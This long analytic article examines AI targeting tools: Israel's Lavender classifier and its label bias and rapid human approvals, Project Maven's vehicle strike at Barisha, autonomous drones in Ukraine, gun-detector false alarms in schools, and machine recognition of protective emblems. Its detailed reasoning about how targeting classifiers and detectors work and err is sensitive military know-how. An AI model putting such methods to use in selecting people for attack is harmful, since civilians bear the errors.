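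Officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not have to check why the system had marked someone or examine the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers knew that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

The army usually attacked these people at home, often at night with their families, because intelligence staff could find them more easily there. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them and helped the army strike once they had entered the house. The army has no hostile conduct to observe in such an attack. In Melzer's reading, a man attacked at home is then a lawful target only if he holds a continuous combat function, so the case for attacking him depends entirely on whether the army has classified him correctly.

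### Features from a talk and a book

Human Rights Watch found technical details in two sources. One is a February 2023 talk by the officer in charge of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

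The second source is a 2021 book that Yossi Sariel, then an officer, wrote under initials. Human Rights Watch identifies him as the head of Unit 8200. Sariel describes a "target machine" that would rate people partly by their social connections. Belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, could make a person look more suspicious. These are the best-known features in the debate about Lavender, but they come from Sariel's description of a very similar machine. Human Rights Watch does not claim to know which features Lavender uses. The Lieber Institute, at the US military academy West Point, lists others that reports attribute to Lavender: communication patterns, names and nicknames, and devices previously associated with militants.

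None of these features is a hostile act, and war changes how informative they are. On 13 October 2023, the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. Suppose that before the war 30% of an armed group's members and 2% of other residents had moved repeatedly. Repeated moves would then have multiplied the odds of membership by 15. If 80% of both groups moved repeatedly after the evacuation order, the feature would no longer distinguish them, but a classifier trained on the earlier data would still count it as evidence of membership. People in an emergency may also change phone numbers or devices, so a phone is not a reliable proxy for its owner, as Human Rights Watch points out.

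### What the military confirms and denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). In a longer statement that June, the IDF called Lavender a tool for directing analysts to information likely to be relevant, and said the claim that it autonomously selected targets was completely false.

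These statements confirm that Lavender exists and that analysts use it. They don't rule out that it rates people, since a database can hold a score for each person. But in a reply that appears in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, the military denied using any AI system that identifies operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk, unless the talk described a different tool that the army had since stopped using.

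Later publications have added more testimony and argument than technical evidence. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock says that each person in Gaza receives a score from 1 to 100 and that people who score above a threshold become targets. Rehak credits journalists for the list of data used for the scores, which includes phone locations, payments, video and family relations, so the paper does not independently confirm the reporting on that point.

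Abraham and Szor (2026) presented the documentary *‘NAZA’* in September 2026, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the interviews as news reports, so the 24 may include some of the original six. The IDF objected that nobody could verify who the speakers were or whether they had served. In a Hebrew commentary, Fabian (2026) calls both the film's claims and its journalistic failures serious, and also criticizes its sourcing and its use of material out of context.

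On 1 October the military answered the film in seven points. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces them. The military says Lavender assists analysts and is not a database of targets approved for attack. No one appears to have published Lavender's list of features, its training data or a record of its tests. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used its digital tools, so investigators cannot trace any known strike to a particular feature.

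### Learning from known members and everyone else

The method in the 2023 talk is *positive-unlabelled learning*, which suits cases where developers have confirmed examples of one category but none of the other. An army may know several hundred members of an armed group but have no confirmed examples of people who do not belong. The SKYNET researchers had the same gap and filled it by treating 100,000 random phones as non-couriers.

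Developers first label the known members and leave everyone else unlabelled. They then train a classifier to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones, although they want to know who is a member. Finally, they score the unlabelled people and rank them by how closely they resemble the labelled members. An officer can then set a threshold and treat everyone above it as a suspect.

Let $x$ be a person's data, $M$ mean that the person is a member, and $L$ that the army has labelled them as one. If every labelled person really is a member, then

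$$P(L\mid x)=P(L\mid M,x)\times P(M\mid x).$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that the army has labelled a member whose data look like $x$. If the labelled members are a random sample of all members, that chance is the same number $c$ whatever the data, and so

$$P(L\mid x)=c\cdot P(M\mid x).$$

Because $c$ is constant, ranking people by their chance of being labelled also ranks them by their chance of being members, so the developers can get the right order without any confirmed non-members.

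Turning a score into a probability of membership also requires $c$, the share of all members the army has labelled. If the army has labelled a tenth of them, a 5% chance of being labelled means a 50% chance of membership. If it has labelled half, the same 5% means only 10%. The army cannot calculate $c$ from the labels alone, because $c$ depends on how many members it has not found. Rehak describes how the system converts statistical likeness into points from 1 to 100. A rating of 80 need not mean an 80% probability of membership.

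### When the labels show who was watched

The method ranks people correctly when its assumption holds, so Human Rights Watch is too sweeping when it objects that applying the method to a large population relies heavily on unsubstantiated guesswork. But the assumption fits intelligence work badly, because an army finds members of an armed group in the places and conversations it already monitors.

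Suppose a population of 100,000 includes 1,000 members of an armed group. The army monitors one large chat group used by members and by their relatives, neighbours and customers. It does not systematically watch the armed group's training site, although phone records show who goes there often. The table compares two ways of finding 100 members to label. For simplicity, it assumes that nobody is in both of the first two rows.

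| Residents | People | Members | Labelled from a random sample of members | Labelled mostly through the chat group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the monitored chat group | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 20 (1%) | 90 (4.5%) |
| Phone often at the training site | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 50 (5%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Everyone else | 97,000 | 300 (0.3%) | 30 (0.03%) | 5 (0.005%) |

With a random sample, people at the training site have the highest chance of being labelled, and dividing each percentage by $c = 0.1$ gives the true share of members in every row. With labels from the chat group, the first two rows change places. The army has labelled 45% of the members in the chat group but only 1% of those at the training site, so $c$ is no longer constant and the classifier learns which people the army is likely to have labelled.

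If the army now flags everyone in the top row, it flags 2,000 people, of whom 1,800 are not members, even though all 100 labels were correct. A test on known members would not reveal the problem. About 90% of those held out for testing would be in the chat group, so the classifier would seem to find 90% of members, when it actually finds 20% (200 of the 1,000).

No public source shows how the Israeli army found the known members it used to train Lavender, so it is unclear how far its labels departed from a random sample. A test that investigated afresh a random sample of the people the classifier has flagged could detect the failure. In the example, about 90% of them would turn out not to be members.

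### What the 10% measured

According to Ynet, the officers said that the intelligence unit ran a test of this kind by checking Lavender's predictions on a random sample, and that the army approved extensive use after the unit concluded that the predictions were 90% accurate. If the check was sound, Lavender's labels cannot have distorted its predictions as badly as in the example. That depends on what the analysts used as confirmation. An analyst who confirmed someone's membership by finding them in the same chat group would have repeated the classifier's mistake.

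The 10% was also a share of the people marked, which comes to about 3,700 people if applied to the whole list. The false alarm rate, the share of non-members who were wrongly marked, would be about 0.2% in a population of about two million. That sounds far better than 10% only because there are so many non-members.

Abraham writes that Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or with none. This suggests that the analysts were checking affiliation. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked is a narrower question, since an organisation like Hamas has political and administrative staff as well as fighters. If Lavender marked a clerk in the Hamas government, a check of affiliation would count the result as correct, even though the clerk could not lawfully be attacked.

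The two kinds of error add up. If $e$ is the share of marked people who have no real affiliation, and $q$ is the share of the remaining people who are affiliated but have protected status, then the share of marked people with protected status is

$$e+(1-e)\,q,$$

assuming that those with no affiliation are all civilians taking no part in hostilities. With $e = 10\%$ and, purely for illustration, $q = 20\%$, the result is 28%, or 10,360 people out of 37,000. No published figure for $q$ exists.

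The number of civilians killed cannot be used to calculate how often Lavender misidentified people as fighters. A Local Call investigation puts civilians at 83% of the dead in Gaza, according to military intelligence data. That share would include relatives who died beside a correctly identified fighter, and people killed in strikes that had nothing to do with Lavender.

A single test is also weak evidence of how accurate the model will be in later use. Human Rights Watch reports that officers set the threshold above which a person could become a target. If they lower it to obtain more targets, they add people with lower scores, and the proportion of errors should rise. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, finds no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

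### Civil defence workers among the examples

One of the officers, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry among the training examples. Fortune (2024) repeated the claim about civil defence workers but could not verify the sources.

Civil defence workers fight fires and dig people out of collapsed buildings. By Melzer's criteria, working for a government that an armed group runs does not make them fighters.

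Putting them among the positive examples changes what the score estimates. Let $F$ mean that a person is a fighter, $D$ that the person is a civil defence worker and not a fighter, and $O$ that the person is an "operative" in the wide sense. Then

$$P(O\mid x)=P(F\mid x)+P(D\mid x).$$

Suppose one man's phone records suggest a 3% chance that he is a fighter and a 75% chance that he is a rescue worker, perhaps because he is called out at night, hurries to bombed buildings and talks to many officials. Another man has a 60% chance of being a fighter and no chance of being a rescue worker. If the classifier's score is the sum of the two chances, the first man scores 78% and the second 60%, so a threshold of 70% selects the rescue worker and leaves out the likely fighter. A more accurate classifier would not correct this, because it would only estimate the sum more precisely.

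An officer's testimony suggests that something like this happened in use. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes the officer as saying that when the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defence personnel, police officers". The officer added: "They help the Hamas government, but they don't really endanger soldiers." The officer's complaint was that bombing such people wasted bombs. If this account is accurate, changing a definition in a dataset changed who could appear on a list for attack, even though neither the law nor the conduct of the people listed had changed.

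Official definitions could widen the category in the same way. Human Rights Watch notes that in the West Bank the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and has detained people merely for belonging to banned groups. Human Rights Watch does not know whether Lavender's developers used similar definitions, but a classifier trained on them would learn to find activists.

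### Nomination and review

The military's main defence is that such tools only suggest where to look. *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) reports a spokesman's position that analysts must still carry out an independent analysis. If they do, the weaknesses described above matter much less. As with SKYNET, even a list with many wrong names can be a useful start if someone establishes each person's status before an attack.

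According to the officers, nobody was required to check the intelligence behind Lavender's choices. A reviewer can correct a classifier only if they consult evidence that the score does not already include and have time to weigh it. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about three weeks of ten-hour days. At an hour each, it would take 3,700 such days.

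Checking only that a target is male catches few of Lavender's errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 errors among 980 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.2%. It misses every man who was wrongly marked, such as a fighter's cousin, a police officer or someone who bought a second-hand phone.

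The military replies that the film's interviewees usually refer to limited, early stages of the work, and that operational bodies outside intelligence plan and approve strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that trained air force and legal officials also take part, and that the air force sometimes redirected missiles in flight when civilians appeared. An intelligence officer who saw only a 20-second check might not have known what happened later.

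But the later safeguards in these accounts mostly concern harm to bystanders and would not necessarily catch a mistake about the target himself. In the seven-point reply, the military says that authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other professionals do the planning, and commanders decide whether to strike. Whether a man belongs to an armed group is therefore decided during identification, the stage that the six officers described. A commander could reopen the question, but the military has not published evidence that commanders regularly did so.

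Some of the official denials are also compatible with the testimony. The military says that AI has "never independently selected targets", and that its binding directives do not allow automatic approval for a fixed number of civilian deaths. Officers could have signed every approval, as the first statement implies, and still have treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision", as Abraham's sources put it. The officers were also describing practice, which may have differed from the directives. On some points, the two sides directly contradict each other. Two officers in the +972 report said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked.

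Sariel's book suggests that quick approval may have been part of the purpose. Abraham quotes its complaint about a "human bottleneck", which covered both finding new targets and deciding whether to approve them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, also describes demand for more strikes, relaying a newspaper account in which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck after about 48 hours and the prime minister asked why it was not 5,000. The army said that it had attacked 15,000 by 10 November. That figure includes buildings, for which the army had a separate system called the Gospel, so it does not measure Lavender's review. Ben Daniel argues that human approval given in seconds reveals very little about who is being killed or why. According to The Jerusalem Post, senior officers also debated whether AI recommendations received enough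 scrutiny.

The army could settle much of this dispute by publishing how often analysts rejected the people whom Lavender marked. If the analysts checked only for sex, the rejection rate would be close to the share of women on the list. If they investigated whether each person was a member of an armed group, the rate should be at least near the 10% error rate that the army found in its own sample. It should be higher if they also removed police officers and rescue workers.

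## A vehicle in Syria, drones in Ukraine and two school gun alerts: from detection to a judgement about a person

SKYNET and Lavender scored people from records of their lives. An *object detector* has the narrower task of finding certain kinds of things in an image. It draws a box around each one and gives it a label, such as "vehicle" or "person", and a confidence score. If the labels do not include "enemy" or "threat", someone has to add that judgement, often based on where the thing is, how it moves or what a person is wearing.

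Sometimes a detector's labels already include part of the judgement about a person. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on drone images with seven labels, including "soldier", "tank" and "vehicle". It had no label for a civilian, a medic or someone surrendering, so it could only label a person a soldier or leave them out. About 75% of its detections matched the annotators' labels in simulated thermal images, and 62% in simulated haze and blur.

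### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that software from Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video and other data. Its part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

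The attack hit a van carrying three men. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat Ahmad Barakat's right hand and badly injured his left. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had finished work at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home. He said they did not know about the raid and saw nothing suspicious on the road.

According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected only that a vehicle was present. The troops decided that it was hostile, for reasons given in a confidential Pentagon report from June 2020. NPR sued for a redacted copy and published its findings in Michigan Public's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11:26 pm, the troops saw the van approach a junction where they had just engaged combatants. It turned onto the road towards the compound, with American soldiers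 about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres while nobody tried to stop it. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit the van as it kept going. The operation's commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said it had "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed".

The evidence of hostile intent was therefore the van's location, its direction and its failure to stop. The location and direction fit Barakat's account equally well, because the shortest route to his village ran through Barisha. The failure to stop is weaker evidence still. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. If neither an attacker nor a farm worker could have stopped in that time, the failure to stop did not help distinguish one from the other.

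Evidence gathered afterwards did not establish that the men were combatants. A pilot took secondary explosions as a sign of weapons in the van, but the Pentagon's reviewers could not determine what had exploded. A defence official had cited initial reports of gunfire from the van, but in a 2020 email another official wrote that there had been none. The military found no weapons, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). An analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were "unlawful enemy belligerents", but US Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

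The US military rejected Barakat's claim, maintaining that the men were combatants who had ignored warning shots, and called the allegations of civilian casualties "not credible". Connecticut Public's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reports that after NPR's investigation, the military opened a second review to make a "final determination" of the men's status. The Zomia Center, which represents Barakat, had given the Pentagon receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the attack. Shabibi writes that the military never released the review's results.

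Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the 2020 analysis focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, and did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. These are separate questions, because even if the troops had made a reasonable mistake, the men would still have been civilians.

It is also uncertain how much difference Maven made. NPR's summary of the 2020 report describes troops seeing the van and does not mention the software. They might have noticed a van driving towards them anyway. But if Manson's account is right, the software detected the van correctly. Let $D$ mean that a detector reports a vehicle, $V$ that a vehicle is there, and $T$ that the vehicle is there and its occupants are lawful targets. Then

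$$P(T\mid D)=P(V\mid D)\times P(T\mid V,D).$$

Developers measure $P(V\mid D)$, the share of reported vehicles that really are vehicles. There was no doubt that the object at Barisha was a vehicle, so a test of the detector would count the case as a success. The whole dispute is about $P(T\mid V,D)$, which depends on who was in the van and what they were doing.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

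One case cannot show whether Maven increased harm to civilians overall. Shabibi looked for a broader pattern in Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the other numbers.

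| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

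American policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants, although the White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. Shabibi adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors. The designation came about nine months before Maven, so the looser rules covered part of the earlier period and all of the later one. A simple comparison of the two periods therefore cannot separate the software's effect from the policy's.

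US Africa Command, which counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, gave another explanation for the rise. Its officials said Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering information that produced more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

Maven may also have arrived some time before it began to affect strikes. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, says that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. If they left it disconnected for months, strikes from those months belong in the "before" column.

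Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so he considers it almost impossible to establish the technology's role in a large enough sample. He is more confident that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which makes Maven's main software platform, replied that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

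In support of that view, a member of the Maven team argued that AI analysis of drone video would have saved the ten civilians killed in a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul, which was carried out without Maven. The argument is plausible when attackers haven't noticed that people are present. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed, and the same ability could reveal a family beside a target. But at Barisha the troops knew the van was there. They needed to know why it was on that road, which a better vehicle detector could not have determined.

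### Everyone in a chosen area

At Barisha, a person made the final judgement, but that step can be very short. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In a test near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in about 2024, reportedly no person made the final judgement.

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described the test to *New Scientist* in 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), he said the company's quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to an AI mode called "Terminator", in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that there were ten drones and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Piloted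 drones sent to inspect the results found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, adds that the test destroyed a truck.

If the account is accurate, these may be the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the account as the manufacturer's claim. The inspection found bodies where the drones had been, but this alone does not show which weapon killed the men or how the software had classified them. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Kokhanovskyy called the operation a test that his side never put into wider use. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

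When a weapon attacks every person it detects in an area, location takes the place of legal status. Whoever draws the boundary decides in advance that everyone inside is a lawful target, and the software only has to detect people.

How reasonable this assumption is depends on the place. On part of the front line that civilians have left, almost everyone may be a soldier and therefore a lawful target. Location is then much better evidence than a trip to Lahore was in the SKYNET data, but it cannot be used to tell who is wounded, who is a medic or who has just surrendered. InternetUA also mentions the danger that such drones will attack their own side's troops.

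A better detector does not reduce these errors. Suppose that 40 people are in the area and the attacker has enough drones for all of them. Thirty-four are soldiers able to fight, three are wounded and out of the fight, two are medics and one is a civilian who stayed behind. A detector that finds half the people in each group would direct attacks at 17 fighting soldiers and, on average, three people with protected status. A perfect detector would direct attacks at all 34 soldiers and all six protected people. It would make no errors in detecting people, but its false alarm rate as a classifier of lawful targets would be 100%, up from 50% for the weaker detector.

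Relying on the boundary also means that the judgement is made at launch and can't be revised. InternetUA reports that the drones lost contact with their operator after entering the area, before they began to search. If a rescue party had arrived then, nobody could have called the drones back. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover a test like this, but not Maven, which leaves the decision to strike to a person.

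### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *The New York Times* investigated the attack and published its findings in August. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) relays the finding that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the victims, Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, had been running for shelter.

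The aircraft was a Molniya, a small winged drone. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage, with object-recognition software that was unencrypted and still readable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone had no link to a human operator and that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the investigators examined the remains of drones from several attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

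This evidence is stronger than that for the Bakhmut test, because there is wreckage to examine and the software can show what the drone was searching for. But it comes from one side of the war. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the sources as Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

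On this account, the software was looking for fuel tanks, and the drone crashed near the three civilians on the way. The software did not mistake them for soldiers, and the judgement about legal status concerned an object. Under Additional Protocol I, a civilian object becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A fuel tank that supplies an army may meet that test, while an identical one that supplies motorists and kitchens may not. Moffett therefore argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, even though the civilians were not the target.

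Castellanos-Jankiewicz also sees a problem with assigning responsibility, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and international criminal law generally requires intent. Others argue that whoever launches such a weapon remains responsible for the precautions and for the damage. In this case, a commander could know that people might be near a city petrol station without foreseeing the crash into a wall. The commander had a duty to weigh harm to them before the launch, regardless of how the drone found the tanks.

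El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), its version of the *Times* report, notes that some experts argue autonomous weapons are safer than other weapons. A drone that recognises a tank might hit it more precisely than an unguided rocket. This argument concerns how accurately a weapon hits the chosen object, but doesn't address whether the object was a lawful target or who was standing beside it.

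### A crisp packet and a clarinet

Companies also sell detectors that search school camera footage for guns. The law of armed conflict does not apply in a school, but police officers may arrive expecting an armed attacker, so a false alert can be dangerous. In two American cases in late 2025, the detector misidentified the object itself, unlike at Barisha.

In October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting with a crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Software made by Omnilert flagged an image of him as showing a gun. Police arrived, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon. He told the television station WBAL that he had been holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out". The position of his hands may have contributed to the alert, but even if the image looks to a person like it shows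 a gun, that does not establish which features the software used.

People had several chances to correct the error. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said that the image had closely resembled a gun and that its process had "functioned as intended" by passing the alert on for rapid human verification. Omnilert was defending the software as a way to prompt a check, and in this case the check reached the right answer but did not prevent the police from coming.

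In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, sent an alert about a pupil carrying a clarinet. The pupil was wearing a military costume for a themed dress-up day and holding the instrument like a shouldered rifle. ZeroEyes has employees look at flagged images before it alerts a school, so a human reviewer also missed the software's mistake. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder, told *The Washington Post* that the company did not think it had made an error, and that sending the police was better than not sending them.

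The reviewer saw the same costume and posture as the software, so the review was not an independent check. Someone at the school might have known about the dress-up day or recognised a member of the band. Alaimo's defence rests on the harm that could follow from missing a real gun, which could justify investigating a doubtful image. But the object was a clarinet, so a test of the detector should count the alert as a false alarm even if calling the police was reasonable.

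Pupils may not bring guns to school, so if the object in either picture had been a gun, the alert would have been better evidence that the pupil had done something wrong. In war, a correctly detected gun is weaker evidence that a person may lawfully be attacked, because hunters and armed police officers, like those in the earlier examples, also carry guns.

A single incident shows that a system can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does. Neither school-security company appears to have published a false alarm rate along with the number of images, camera-hours or alerts it is based on. Suppose a district runs 5,000 cameras for seven hours a day over 180 school days, no gun appears on camera, and the software sends one false alert. The district could correctly report either one false alert in 6.3 million camera-hours or that 100% of its alerts were false. Neither figure would show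 how often the software misses real guns, because there were none to detect.

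## Red crosses, white flags and raised hands: recognising the signs of protection

Military dress and frequent travel only correlate with being a fighter, whereas people display a red cross or raise their hands to show that others may not attack them. A classifier that looks for these signs therefore has a better starting point than one that looks for suspicious journeys. But the signs do not themselves give people protection, and many protected people show none of them.

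### What the emblem adds

The red cross became a protective emblem under the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and medical services may now use any of four emblems. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) explains that Additional Protocol I also allows versions of the emblems that infrared devices can detect, as well as light signals, radio signals and radar beacons.

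The red cross emblem shows protection but does not create it. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols protect medics, hospitals and the wounded because of their work or condition. An army that knows a building is a working hospital is not allowed to attack it just because its roof has no emblem. Painting a red cross on an ammunition store would not give it protected status.

An emblem also works only if the attacker sees and respects it. Hinck and colleagues point to attacks on designated facilities in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and al-Atareb, Syria, in 2021, even though GPS data for protected zones had been transmitted. They add that someone launching a long-range weapon may be unable to see a cross painted at the point of impact.

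### Who is out of the fight

Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a person is hors de combat if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unable to defend themselves because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness. In every case they must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. The rule covers anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat in the circumstances, so an attacker's sincere belief that a man was still fighting does not determine whether he was protected.

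Wood (2025) stresses in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that even a badly wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. What an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing, while the pilot of a fast aircraft may have almost no way to tell that an earlier pass has left a soldier helpless.

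*The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) finds no definitive list of signs of surrender. A soldier on land usually lays down his weapon and raises his hands, but if the enemy surprises him, he may raise his hands while still carrying it. A tank commander might turn the main gun away and have the crew climb out. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to proving international crimes, lists waggling the wings and opening the cockpit as signs for aircrew.

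The white flag is ambiguous. The Dominican Republic's military manual treats it as a possible sign of surrender, but several states reject that reading, and the flag traditionally means only a wish to talk. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. Jasutis and colleagues report that one group of Argentines was apparently trying to surrender while another was not.

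The same gesture can also have different legal effects. Under the American manual, an offer of surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Suppose the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one aircraft, then raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second pilot cannot land and take them prisoner, so on this view their gesture does not protect them. Even a program that recognised raised hands perfectly would not have checked whether the surrender could feasibly be accepted.

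### A weapon that can refuse a target

The most modest proposal for using these signs lets a machine stop an attack but not start one. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call it "minimally-just" AI. People choose the target as usual and send its details to the weapon. If the weapon's sensors then detect an unexpected protected symbol, protected place or sign of surrender, the weapon aborts the strike and records the decision for later review.

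They contrast this with Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype that would check proposed attacks against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such a program has to assess everything that makes an attack permissible, including proportionality, whereas one that only vetoes attacks has to look for just a few things. They think a missile with an advanced seeker could use technology that already existed in 2018 to look for a red cross.

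Galliott and Scholz report no trial of such a weapon. The nearest experimental evidence they discuss concerns traffic signs. One team added markings that looked like wear and tear to a stop sign, and a neural network misread it as a 45-mph sign every time. A second team tested altered stop signs with a detector, which has to find a sign in a scene before classifying it, and it recognised them correctly every time. The second team attributed the first result partly to the experimenters' perfect cropping of the pictures by hand. These findings give some reason to think that a moving weapon could still recognise a worn or defaced red cross, but they are weaker evidence about surrender, which has no single standard shape as a stop sign does.

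The paper anticipates that enemies will display false emblems, but argues that these are conspicuous, so cross-checking them with the Red Cross could expose the fraud. Because the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* signs, people could also decide beforehand that an emblem was false and order the strike anyway. This leaves the attacker free to act against a fraud, but it also means that the veto cannot correct people who have wrongly dismissed a genuine emblem.

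### Emblems for sensors, and bodies as emblems

Hinck and colleagues want emblems that a weapon can detect with more than one kind of sensor. In their design, a hospital sends out a radar signal. An approaching weapon locates the source and checks a database for a protected facility registered there. It then sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital, and if the tag responds, the weapon breaks off the attack.

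Each step needs equipment and a connection. The authors suggest referring unclear cases to a person if the weapon cannot reach the database. They also suggest that an authority such as the ICRC issue digital certificates, so that it could revoke a misused emblem. A standard certificate takes one to two kilobytes and a passive radio tag holds about one, so the certificate might not fit without compression.

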